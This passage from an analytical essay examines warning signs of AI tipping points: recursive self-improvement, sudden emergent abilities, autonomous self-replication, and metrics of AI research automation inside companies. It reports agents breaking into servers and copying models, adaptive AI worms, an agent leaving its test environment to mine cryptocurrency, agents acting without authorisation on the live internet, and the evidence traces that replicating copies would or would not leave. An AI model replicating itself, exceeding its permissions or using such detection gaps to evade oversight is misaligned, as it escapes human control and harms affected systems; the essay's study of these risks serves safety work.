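where *a* is how much a small improvement in AI raises research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that reaches the next system, and σ is how much harder research becomes after the same improvement. Suppose an improvement could raise productivity by 10%, half of that gets through, and the added difficulty costs 4%. Then *R* is 5/4, or 1.25. Above one, small gains grow from one generation to the next. Below one, they fade.

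Here the system can return to its path of expected progress. If improvements feed back without delay, a lead over that path shrinks at the rate *k* = *v*σ(1 − *R*), where *v* is the pace of progress. As *R* rises from 0.5 to 0.95, *k* falls tenfold, so critical slowing down should in principle occur.

This warning sign would be very hard to see, because an observer would need to watch many recoveries and each would take years. At the starting values of Burtsev's reference scenario, *v*σ is 1/12 per year, so with *R* at 0.5 a lead takes 24 years to shrink by about two thirds. That scenario puts human-level general AI in 2050 if there is no feedback, which looks too slow today, but even at ten times the pace one recovery would take more than two years.

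Burtsev doesn't propose looking for slower recovery, and warns that even after *R* passes one, the effect may look like ordinary acceleration. In one scenario, *R* rises slightly above one and falls back well before AI reaches the human level. There is no obvious takeoff, but AI reaches that level after about 13 years instead of 24. More computing power or more staff can also speed up progress without changing *R*. The slope of a capability curve therefore can't show which side of the tipping point AI research is on.

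Data on the feedback could reveal an approaching threshold: how much a better model raises research productivity, how much of that gain reaches the next model, how long a development cycle takes, and how quickly research gets harder. Burtsev acknowledges that existing evidence isn't enough to estimate *a*, χ or σ separately, so the scenarios are not forecasts.

One company's data might not be enough either, because improvements spread between companies. Suppose two companies each have an *R* of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's advances. Their combined *R* is then 1.1, although neither would see a self-amplifying loop internally.

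This tipping point need not coincide with any developer's trigger condition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes full automation of AI research from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without extra labour or computing power. A company could meet a trigger condition based on replacing its staff while *R* is still below one, or *R* could rise above one while people still do much of the work.

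### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The closest thing to a tipping point that AI researchers have observed is a model gaining an ability abruptly. *Emergence* (2025) quotes a 2022 definition by Jason Wei and colleagues, who called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Typically, models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain size, and then they do much better. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, a developer could find no sign of them in a smaller model and be surprised when the next one had them.

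Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps could be a mirage caused by the choice of metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the dispute, all-or-nothing measures such as exact match show sharp jumps, while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly and predictably. The same arithmetic applies to the 100-step project described earlier, where a steady fall in errors per step turned a useless agent into a useful one.

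Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with a 1% success rate will score zero on a 100-question test more than a third of the time, so a developer may record "no ability" for several model generations while the ability is growing. The developer can avoid much of this surprise by also recording the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, although the jump in practical usefulness would still be real.

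The choice of metric doesn't explain every jump, though. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared five sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models with copies saved throughout training. Each size was trained ten times, with only the random starting point changed. On a simple copying task, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then shot up between one saved copy and the next. The timing of the jump varied at random between runs. Larger models jumped earlier on average, and some of the smallest never jumped.

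Plotting a probability can also hide early progress, because a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand is invisible on an ordinary chart. But Baherwani and colleagues also trained networks on an artificial puzzle and tracked the loss, the measure of prediction error that Schaeffer's side of the dispute expects to change smoothly. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped sharply each time the network learned another piece of the puzzle.

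The researchers also traced most of the jump to 16 attention heads, components that select which earlier words a language model uses when predicting the next one. When they copied these heads' attention patterns from just after the jump into the model from just before it, the earlier model gained most of the new ability. The change was therefore small and specific, and someone who knew what to look for might see it forming.

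### Forecasting a jump from inside the network

Earlier work had found such hidden progress. In 2022, Boaz Barak and colleagues showed that networks learning a puzzle about odd and even sums make steady internal progress while their scores stay flat. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network that had learned a form of addition. The network first memorised its examples and much later seemed to learn the general rule suddenly, but the parts that carry out the rule had been growing well before its scores improved. Measures that track an ability's components before the ability works are called progress measures.

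These explanations came after the fact, but an alarm has to work in advance. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested an alarm by training 45 very small language models on an artificial language. The aim was to forecast induction, the ability to notice that a sequence has appeared before and continue it in the same way. Thirty of the models could learn this. Howe built the other 15 so that they couldn't, either by removing all repetition from their training data or by giving them too few layers.

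Induction depends on an attention head that attends to the previous word. Howe's alarm went off when such a head reached a set strength, typically 975 training steps before induction appeared, or about 15% of the training run. The alarm also predicted almost perfectly which runs would learn induction sooner. An alarm based on the loss ranked the runs equally well, but typically went off only 50 steps before induction appeared. None of the 15 blocked models set off the attention-head alarm.

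Boettiger and Hastings found that ecology lacked cases where the collapse never comes. The blocked models provide the equivalent here, because they never gain the ability. In a second artificial language, looking at the previous word was useful for a different reason, and the alarm went off falsely in all ten blocked models. Howe fixed this by also requiring the copying behaviour itself to improve slightly. The suitable version of the alarm never went off falsely in any of the study's 33 blocked models, though with a sample that size, the actual rate of false alarms could still be as high as 9%.

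Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the model, more than doubled the time between alarm and ability, so a forecast of "975 steps from now" would have failed. But the alarm still came about 84% of the way through the time the ability took to appear, so Howe changed the forecast to a ratio and fixed it before testing it on five new runs. All five fell within the predicted range.

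Other forecasts need less access to a model's internals. Howe describes a 2025 method by Tatsuya Aoyama and Ethan Gotlieb Wilcox that uses the training settings and data statistics to predict when induction will form, though it gives the same prediction for every run with the same settings. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method that uses scores on simpler tasks to predict later abilities in larger models. The survey concludes that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable.

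None of this work yet provides an alarm for a critical capability level. Howe forecast one simple ability whose precursor was already known, and points out that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. A large developer also has only one main training run at a time and no blocked copies for measuring false alarms. AI research automation is even harder to forecast, because it combines many skills that may arrive at different times, and some of its progress comes from better tools after training.

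A developer might still use this approach for a single skill that the rest depend on, if researchers could find its precursor. If the 84% ratio held in a large training run where the skill appears on day 60, the warning would come around day 51. That would leave nine days to pause the run or prepare tests, but METR alone needs one to two weeks to test a model.

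## How would a crossing into autonomous replication show itself?

An AI system can replicate autonomously if it can obtain computing resources, run working copies of itself on them and keep those copies running, all without human help. Until 2026, most evidence came from tests of individual steps. Researchers have since watched AI agents complete the whole sequence, but only in staged tests against easy targets. Outside such tests, the clearest sign of a crossing would be that each copy produces more than one lasting successor on average, because the number of copies can then grow by itself.

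What counts as a copy is unclear. A full copy includes the model's weights, but the essay *personality self replicators* describes a smaller kind. Agents such as OpenClaw consist of a few text files and an open-source program that sends prompts to a language model running elsewhere. Such an agent can spread by copying only the text files, though it depends on a model that someone else may be able to switch off.

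The ability to self-replicate is also different from the inclination to do it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines self-replication as copying that nobody explicitly asked for, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found no evidence that models attempt it spontaneously. The tests below measure what agents can do when told to replicate.

### A level that developers have dropped

Anthropic originally required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. In 2024 it demoted this level to a checkpoint, and in February 2026 it removed replication from its thresholds. In 2025 OpenAI moved replication from the categories it tracks to those it only researches, so a model's ability to replicate no longer delays its release. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had a level for models that could acquire resources and run more copies of themselves, but the 2025 revision left it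 out.

Anthropic's reason was that the abilities didn't call for stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's was that the threat was too poorly understood. Both reasons were easier to defend when models failed at most of the steps. Anthropic removed the level in the same month it released Claude Opus 4.6, the first model to do well in a test of the whole sequence, although the result didn't come out until May.

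Other frameworks still cover replication. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess, and replication is one of the abilities that could lead to it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* treats self-replication as a separate risk. One of its tests checks whether an agent will copy itself to survive when an automatic process keeps cutting back the service it runs. But none of the three American developers has promised to declare a crossing, because none has a trigger condition specifically for replication.

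### Testing the steps separately

RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, installing a copy on new machines, and staying on those machines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so if the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 7% of them will score above 50%.

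AISI has followed 11 of these tasks over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and had more trouble installing copies and keeping access to the machines.

The steps that look easy may still be hard in practice. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies require. AISI's tasks include simplified versions of these checks, but AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rated the evidence on replication "speculative", a grade it gave to none of the other seven properties it assessed. Its review covers models up to mid-2025, before any of the results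 below.

### Ten steps in a row

Suppose replication takes ten necessary steps, each with the same chance of success and independent of the others. As with the 100-step project described earlier, the chances multiply, so the chance of completing all ten is the chance of success at one step raised to the tenth power.

| Success at each step | All ten steps | All ten, with one retry at each step |
|---|---|---|
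| 50% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 80% | 11% | 66% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% |

A rise in the success rate on each step from 50% to 80% is easy to see in tests of single steps, but would hardly show in a test of the whole ten-step sequence. Twenty attempts at the sequence would almost certainly produce no successes at the start of the rise, and there would still be a one-in-ten chance of none at the end. Component scores therefore give an earlier warning, but it can come much too early, because a system that does nine steps easily still fails if it can't do the tenth.

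An average success rate across steps can hide a single weak step. If a model succeeds 99% of the time at each of nine steps and 10% of the time at the tenth, its average is 90%, but it completes the sequence only 9% of the time, compared with 35% if it succeeded 90% of the time at every step. A developer should therefore report the success rate at the weakest step as well as the average, and look most closely at any new model that improves on that step.

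The last column shows how much a single retry could help. At 80% per step, it raises the chance of completing the sequence from 11% to 66%. This assumes that the first failure does no damage, that nobody notices it, and that the retry also has an 80% chance of success. If a model succeeds 80% of the time because it can handle 80% of machines and never the rest, retrying on the same machine won't help, and the model would have to move to another one.

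Failures can also be correlated across steps. If the same runs fail at every step and the other runs fail at none, 80% success at each step means 80% success overall. Multiplying the scores for each step can therefore give an estimate that is far too low, so a developer has to run the whole sequence now and then to check.

### The whole sequence in 2026

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. An agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model onto it and get the copy to answer requests. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied an openly available model instead.

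| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 |

These figures exclude runs in which the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. All six models broke into the server at high rates, including the two that never produced a copy. Tracking break-ins separately would have given some warning before GPT-5.4, while the overall score was still zero.

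The researchers divided the task into eight milestones. If these were equally hard and independent, the three Claude models would have passed each one about 70%, 80% and 97% of the time. On that assumption, errors per milestone fell from about 20% to 3% in three months, so multiplication across milestones explains only part of the jump in overall success from 16% to 81%. An outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considered this trajectory the new part of the result.

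Open-weight models, which anyone can download, copied themselves less reliably. The largest, with 122 billion parameters, gained full control of the server in 64% of runs but produced a working copy in only 19%. Most of the runs that gained control but produced no copy failed just after the break-in, when a second agent had to take over and find the model's files. A smaller model gained control most often, in 81% of runs, but produced a copy in only 13%, while another gained control in 58% and produced a copy in 33%.

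Some of the copies then made further copies. The 122-billion-parameter model succeeded in 9% of runs at the second machine and 6% at the third, but the machines had different weaknesses, which may explain the decline. In a separate demonstration, a smaller model spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction. Each target had one easy weakness and no defences.

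In June, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) described a more varied test in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and theirs used an open-weight model to plan its attacks. They released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses. After seven days it had spread to 20.4 machines on average, through about five generations of copies. The researchers left out any ability to hide, so the test doesn't measure how long such copies would last against people trying to remove them.

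In the most recent study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic looked at much smaller models. They found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, reached all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials. If small models kept improving at their past rate, they would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

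Critics dispute how much this shows. The software executive Gregory Kurtzer objected that the testers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines needed no password (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The researchers accept part of this. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes them calling the results an upper bound and saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

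The objection is a good reason not to treat these results as a crossing, but a weaker reason not to treat them as a warning, because a warning has to come while something is still missing. The results do not yet show replication against real defences, long-term survival or, for small models, reliability over the whole sequence.

### When copies make further copies

Let *R* be the average number of lasting copies that each copy produces, where a lasting copy survives long enough to try copying itself in turn. (Burtsev's *R*, in the model of AI self-improvement described earlier, is a different quantity, although its threshold is also one.) One system leaves *R* copies, those leave *R*² and so on. If *R* is below one, the expected size of the whole chain, including the original, is

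1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *R*).

The other columns in this table assume that the number of successors varies at random around *R*, following a Poisson distribution.

| *R* | Expected size of chain | Chains that end without a single copy | Chains that reach 20 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% | 14% |

Every chain in the table dies out, but the chains get longer as *R* approaches one, which could serve as a warning. If 1,000 chains start each year and security firms notice only those that reach 20 systems, the firms would see about one a year with *R* at 0.5 and about a hundred with *R* at 0.9. This lengthening is related to the slow recovery of ecosystems near a tipping point, but it is easier to observe because each chain can be counted separately.

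Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic for infections that jump from animals to people. In Zaire in the 1980s, mpox passed between people only in short chains that died out. In 2022 it spread around the world. The precedent is imperfect, because the later outbreak involved a different strain and spread mainly through sexual contact, in networks where it could reach many more people. Epidemiologists could tell from the short chains that the virus could pass from person to person, but not what *R* would be in a different setting.

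Applying this to AI is an inference, and the same difficulty arises. An agent might have an *R* above one among unprotected household devices and close to zero in a well-guarded company. A constant *R* of about 1.5 would account for 20 infected machines in five generations in the network that Guan and colleagues built, but that network had planted weaknesses and no defenders.

A low success rate doesn't guarantee a low *R* either. If a copy succeeds in 9% of its attempts, as the 122-billion-parameter model did at its second machine, it needs about 11 attempts to produce one successor on average. A copy that can keep trying unnoticed for weeks might make thousands of attempts, though many would fail for the same reason.

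*R* can also change within a chain, because agents can write down what worked for later copies instead of relying on chance mutations as a virus does. Zhou and Freeman let small models leave such notes, and success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% later. If *R* rose in the same proportion, a chain that began at 0.6 would reach about 1.1. *personality self replicators* similarly argues that evolution among agents that spread as text files could make the problem escalate quickly once it begins.

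The warning depends on *R* rising slowly. The success rate rose about fivefold between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. If a new model multiplied *R* by as much, *R* could go from 0.3 to 1.5 in one release. Chains would average 1.4 systems before the release, which nobody would notice, and could grow without limit after it.

*R* would also be hard to measure near the threshold. Ten chains with 100 systems in total would give an estimate of 0.9 with a standard error of about 0.1, so the true value could already be above one. A chain dying out doesn't prove that *R* is below one, because about 42% of chains would die out by chance even at an *R* of 1.5.

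### Who would see the evidence

Laboratory tests may never be realistic enough to show that a model can replicate in the outside world. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* points out that responsible researchers may be unable to run a fully realistic test for the most dangerous properties. The final evidence would then have to come from incidents.

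Some incidents already involve parts of the sequence. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which researchers linked to Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, which is a way of obtaining resources. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test in July 2026 in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

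AISI could see those transfers because the agents were running on its own research systems. Once copies run elsewhere, others hold the evidence. The table is inferred from how each kind of copy would work, not from known cases.

| Where the copies run | Who could notice first | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | The developer | Unexplained jobs and large outgoing transfers |
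| Rented cloud machines | Cloud and payment companies | Failed identity checks, linked accounts, steady use of AI chips |
| Hijacked company servers | Their owners and security firms | Break-ins followed by the installation of a model |
| Household devices | Internet providers, or nobody | Unusual traffic between devices |
| Agents that call a commercial model | The model's provider | Near-identical instructions from many accounts |

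Cloud companies' records would be especially useful, because a replicating system that rents its machines must keep paying for them. But each company sees only its own customers. The four machines in the demonstration by Air and colleagues belonged to three providers, so no provider could have seen the whole chain from its own records. To measure chain length, somebody would have to combine the providers' reports, including reports of chains that had already died out.

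Smaller models would leave less evidence. A model with 122 billion parameters takes up tens or hundreds of gigabytes, so transferring it may stand out. The compressed one-billion-parameter model that Saxton ran on a home computer is a 768-megabyte file, smaller than many films. It switched on a garage light that was not on its list of three permitted devices, so a model that small is probably far from replicating. But if smaller models gain the abilities of larger ones, as Zhou and Freeman expect, large transfers will become a less reliable sign of replication.

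Even with good records, there would be little time to detect the spread. Zhou and Freeman expect replicators on household devices to spread slowly, taking days to double in number. At one doubling every three days, a single device becomes about 1,000 in a month and a million in two. If companies pooled their reports once a month, a chain could already have a thousand members by the time the reports first showed it growing.

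## Which signals inside an AI company track the automation of its research?

Most evidence that an AI company is automating its research stays inside that company, whereas a replicating AI system would leave evidence with many companies. The company sees the signals first and chooses which to publish. Early signals such as test scores are weak evidence of how much research has sped up. Signals such as staffing and spending reflect real changes in how the company works, but they appear late and can have other causes. The best single signal is probably how often AI agents need human intervention to succeed, though it is also ambiguous on its own.

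*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics of four kinds: experimental, survey-based, operational and organisational. It recommends combining them because each has weaknesses that others can offset. The table lists the strongest candidates. The paper sets no values that would count as a crossing, so the third column is inferred from what each metric measures.

| Kind | Strongest metrics | Change that would suggest a crossing | Timing |
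|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI alone compared with people and with mixed teams | People no longer improve on what AI does alone | Leads |
| Survey | Staff estimates of uplift; AI's part in major decisions | Managers adopt AI's plans for training runs almost unchanged | Roughly current |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work | Researchers do little except direct and check agents | Lags slightly |
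| Organisational | Computing power for internal agents; capital share of spending; permissions | Agents may start large training runs without approval | Mostly lags |

### Experiments on research skills

Tests can show that AI can do a job before anyone gives it the job. The most informative design gives the same research tasks to people, to AI, and to people working with AI. As long as the mixed teams do best, people still add something. If AI alone did as well as the mixed teams across a wide range of research tasks, there would be a strong case that it could replace staff. However, the comparison is expensive, and its result depends on the people's skill and the choice of tasks.

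Anthropic published parts of such a comparison in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). In one test, Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and asked to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result doesn't mean real training runs are 52 times faster.

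A second experiment gave agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers working for about a week closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing, or $22.50 per agent-hour. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

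Choosing what to do next is closer to the work that people still do. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked various models for a better next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time. In an even mix of the two, a model with rates of 64% and 20% would be rated higher about 42% of the time, still behind the researchers. A random sample of decisions would make a better indicator, because a result above 50% would mean that the model's suggestions were usually rated above the researchers' choices.

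### Asking the staff

Surveys take little effort to run and cover work that no test measures. Anthropic relied on one in February 2026, when its tests could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job. It asked 16 staff members whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five initially chose an answer above the lowest option. After following up with them, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

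METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds that this survey could not show that the capability was very unlikely. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same unanimous result as 16 who put it at 1%. The survey also opened with a statement that it was a main input on ruling the level in or out, and it included a table of questions about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could have pushed answers down, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.

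One of those five people never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no, as METR (2026) pointed out in the original version of its review. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, based on its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating an important field. It also objected that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a large acceleration, since AI could carry out all the experiments while people only chose the direction. For future surveys, METR recommends more participants, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%.

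In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company stated more cautiously in its August risk report that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Both could be true, because the company's research as a whole can speed up by less than individual output increases.

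These surveys covered different questions, so they don't form a time series. In an earlier one, Anthropic (2025) asked 132 engineers and researchers how AI was changing their work. The February survey was about replacing a junior colleague, and the March poll was about output. To detect a crossing, a company would need to ask a comparable group the same questions every few months.

Even then, people may misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR recruited experienced open-source developers and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.8-fold. Anthropic's staff have better models and more practice with them, so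 there is no strong reason to expect the same error, but the trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes two problems that arose when METR tried to repeat the exercise with newer tools. Developers kept some work out of the study because they expected AI to speed it up, so the remaining tasks would make AI look less useful than it is. Many developers also now run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. A developer who used to finish one task an hour might now run four at once, each taking two hours, and so finish twice as many tasks per hour even though each takes twice as long. METR is considering other methods, including automated analysis of the agents' transcripts.

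Another problem is that asking how much AI speeds up current work ignores how AI changes which work a company does, as a reader argued in a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors in Anthropic's software. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Counting that as four years saved would exaggerate the gain, because without AI nobody would have spent four years on it.

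The other survey metric in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* measures how much AI influences high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a training run or how to divide computing power between teams. It may be the better signal, because these decisions are among the last tasks that people are likely to hand over to AI. Companies have reason to keep the answers private because they would reveal strategy, and researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

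### Records of daily work

Operational metrics come from the company's own systems, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. The paper suggests software that logs how researchers divide their time between doing the work and directing or checking AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead mostly published figures on what the agents do. The main sources are the June post and two publications from September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

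| Figure | Latest value | Earlier value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude (Anthropic) | Over 80%, May 2026 | Low single digits before February 2025 | Close to its ceiling |
| Code merged per engineer (Anthropic) | 8 times the 2024 level, second quarter of 2026 | Flat from 2021 to 2024 | Measures quantity |
| Success on the most open-ended tasks (Anthropic) | 76%, May 2026 | About 26% six months before | Claude judges success |
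| Research and development work led by Claude (Anthropic) | 26%, August 2026 | Under 1%, February 2026 | Claude rates the work |
| Agent-workdays per human workday (OpenAI) | 3.1, mid-August 2026 | Below 1 before June 2026 | Measures running time |
| Experiments per active experimenter (OpenAI) | Record high, August 2026 | Lower since tracking began in January 2025 | Computing power grew too |
| Successful tasks of 4–8 human hours that needed an intervention (OpenAI) | More than half, over six months | No comparable figure | Doesn't show why people stepped in |

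The share of code written by AI was a useful signal while it was rising from almost nothing, but at over 80% it has little room to rise further. Agents' total running time has no ceiling, but an agent that makes no progress for eight hours still adds eight hours to the total.

The share of work that Claude leads is closer to what Anthropic's replacement condition describes. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts that share at 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into a tree of categories. One Claude model studied how staff did each kind of task, and another rated AI's role in it on Epoch AI's scale of automation. AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the result. Claude collaborated on or led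 more than 90% of the measured work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

The rise in this share may look more abrupt than the change behind it. A task is counted only once AI leads it, so the share doesn't reflect AI doing a growing part of the task before then. Because most of the work is already at the collaborating stage, the share could jump again without a matching jump in ability. Publishing the share at every step of the scale would make it easier to see work moving toward the leading stage in advance. Having people rate a random sample of the tasks would also show whether Claude's ratings are too generous or too strict.

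How often researchers have to intervene is a better signal because it tracks what people still contribute. If they rarely had to correct agents even on tasks that take a person several days, full automation of that kind of work would be close. OpenAI hadn't reached that stage, since more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one intervention. High-level planning also made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote.

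But interventions can also fall because people have stopped looking closely. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the intervention rate doesn't distinguish people who understand an agent's code from people who just try again when something fails. In their data from leading open-source AI projects, regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes made with AI, and to 46% for other changes. These figures suggest that reviewers write about as many comments as before but spread them over almost three times as much code.

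When interventions fall, a company can count defects to judge whether the agents are improving or people are missing mistakes. Each month, reviewers check a random sample of the agents' work with the same care. If they find fewer faults as interventions fall, the agents are probably improving. If they find more, people are probably missing things. This method can be slow, because some research mistakes come to light only long afterwards.

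Another operational metric is the number of incidents in which AI tries to subvert the research. This number indicates how much oversight the company needs, but it can be low at any level of automation. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's live monitoring blocked about one in 47,000 agent actions in August. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review roughly the 50 most urgent. At that scale, the number of incidents a company finds depends heavily on how well its automatic filters work.

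### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic itself says that the eightfold rise in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. The simplest way to estimate the real gain is to ask how much of the work coding makes up. If coding takes a share *s* of researchers' time and becomes *g* times faster while everything else stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

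1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*g*).

If coding is half the work and becomes eight times faster, the overall speedup is 1/(0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the pace. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports an example in which human review became a new bottleneck as engineers produced more code.

The effect could be larger than the formula implies. The formula assumes that each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code, so code could grow only as fast as research, by a factor of 1.8. Anthropic measured eight times as much code. If the new code is as useful as the old, that assumption is wrong, and researchers may be using code in place of other work, for example by running ten quick experiments instead of thinking for a day about which one to run.

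Economists have a standard way to model such substitution. In its simplest form, with both kinds of work equally important, research output is the square root of the product of code and other work. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The table shows what happens when code is a better or worse substitute for other work. It assumes that researchers originally spent half their time coding and now divide their time to produce the most research.

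| How well code replaces other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Speed-up of all the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| Well (elasticity 2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The answer barely changes, because the eightfold figure already reflects both how fast coding has become and how much code researchers find worth writing. A company with records of how much time its researchers now spend coding can use the middle columns to tell which row applies to it.

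The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is as useful as before. Developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI now needs 1.8 times as many lines for the same function, useful code has increased about 4.4-fold and the speed-up falls to 2.1. If half of that code is also unneeded, the speed-up is only 1.5. A 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog offers a similar guess, that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. However, all these estimates are too pessimistic in assuming that AI helps only with code.

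Anthropic's trigger condition concerns the pace of AI progress, which depends on computing power as well as on researchers. Suppose the pace is proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power of 0.55, a rough guess at how much their work matters compared with computing power. If researchers work 1.5 times as fast, progress is then 1.25 times as fast, and if they work 2.8 times as fast, it is 1.8 times as fast. Progress doubles, reaching the threshold, when they work 3.5 times as fast, so the staff's median estimate of four would put Anthropic past it. The same code record and staff poll could therefore mean that Anthropic is far below the threshold or just past it, depending on assumptions that outsiders can't check.

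Small increases in the share of research that is automated can also speed up research a lot when automation is nearly complete. If AI does its share of the work 20 times faster than people, then by Amdahl's law research goes about seven times faster when that share is 90%, ten times faster at 95% and 20 times faster at 100%. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that automating a final bottleneck could greatly accelerate progress and yet appear as only a small change in the metrics.

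### Spending, staff and permissions

Organisational metrics are the easiest to audit because companies already keep most of the records. As AI takes over research, spending should shift from salaries to computing. This would raise the capital share, which is computing's share of research and development spending. A company that spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on other research and development costs has a capital share of 75%. If it then doubles its computing budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 86%, even if AI does no more of the research than before.

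How the company uses its computing power is more informative. If its own agents use a growing share compared with outside customers, AI is probably doing more of the research. This comparison helps separate automation from general growth. Anthropic's first published breakdown covers a single week in July 2026, so it can't yet show a trend.

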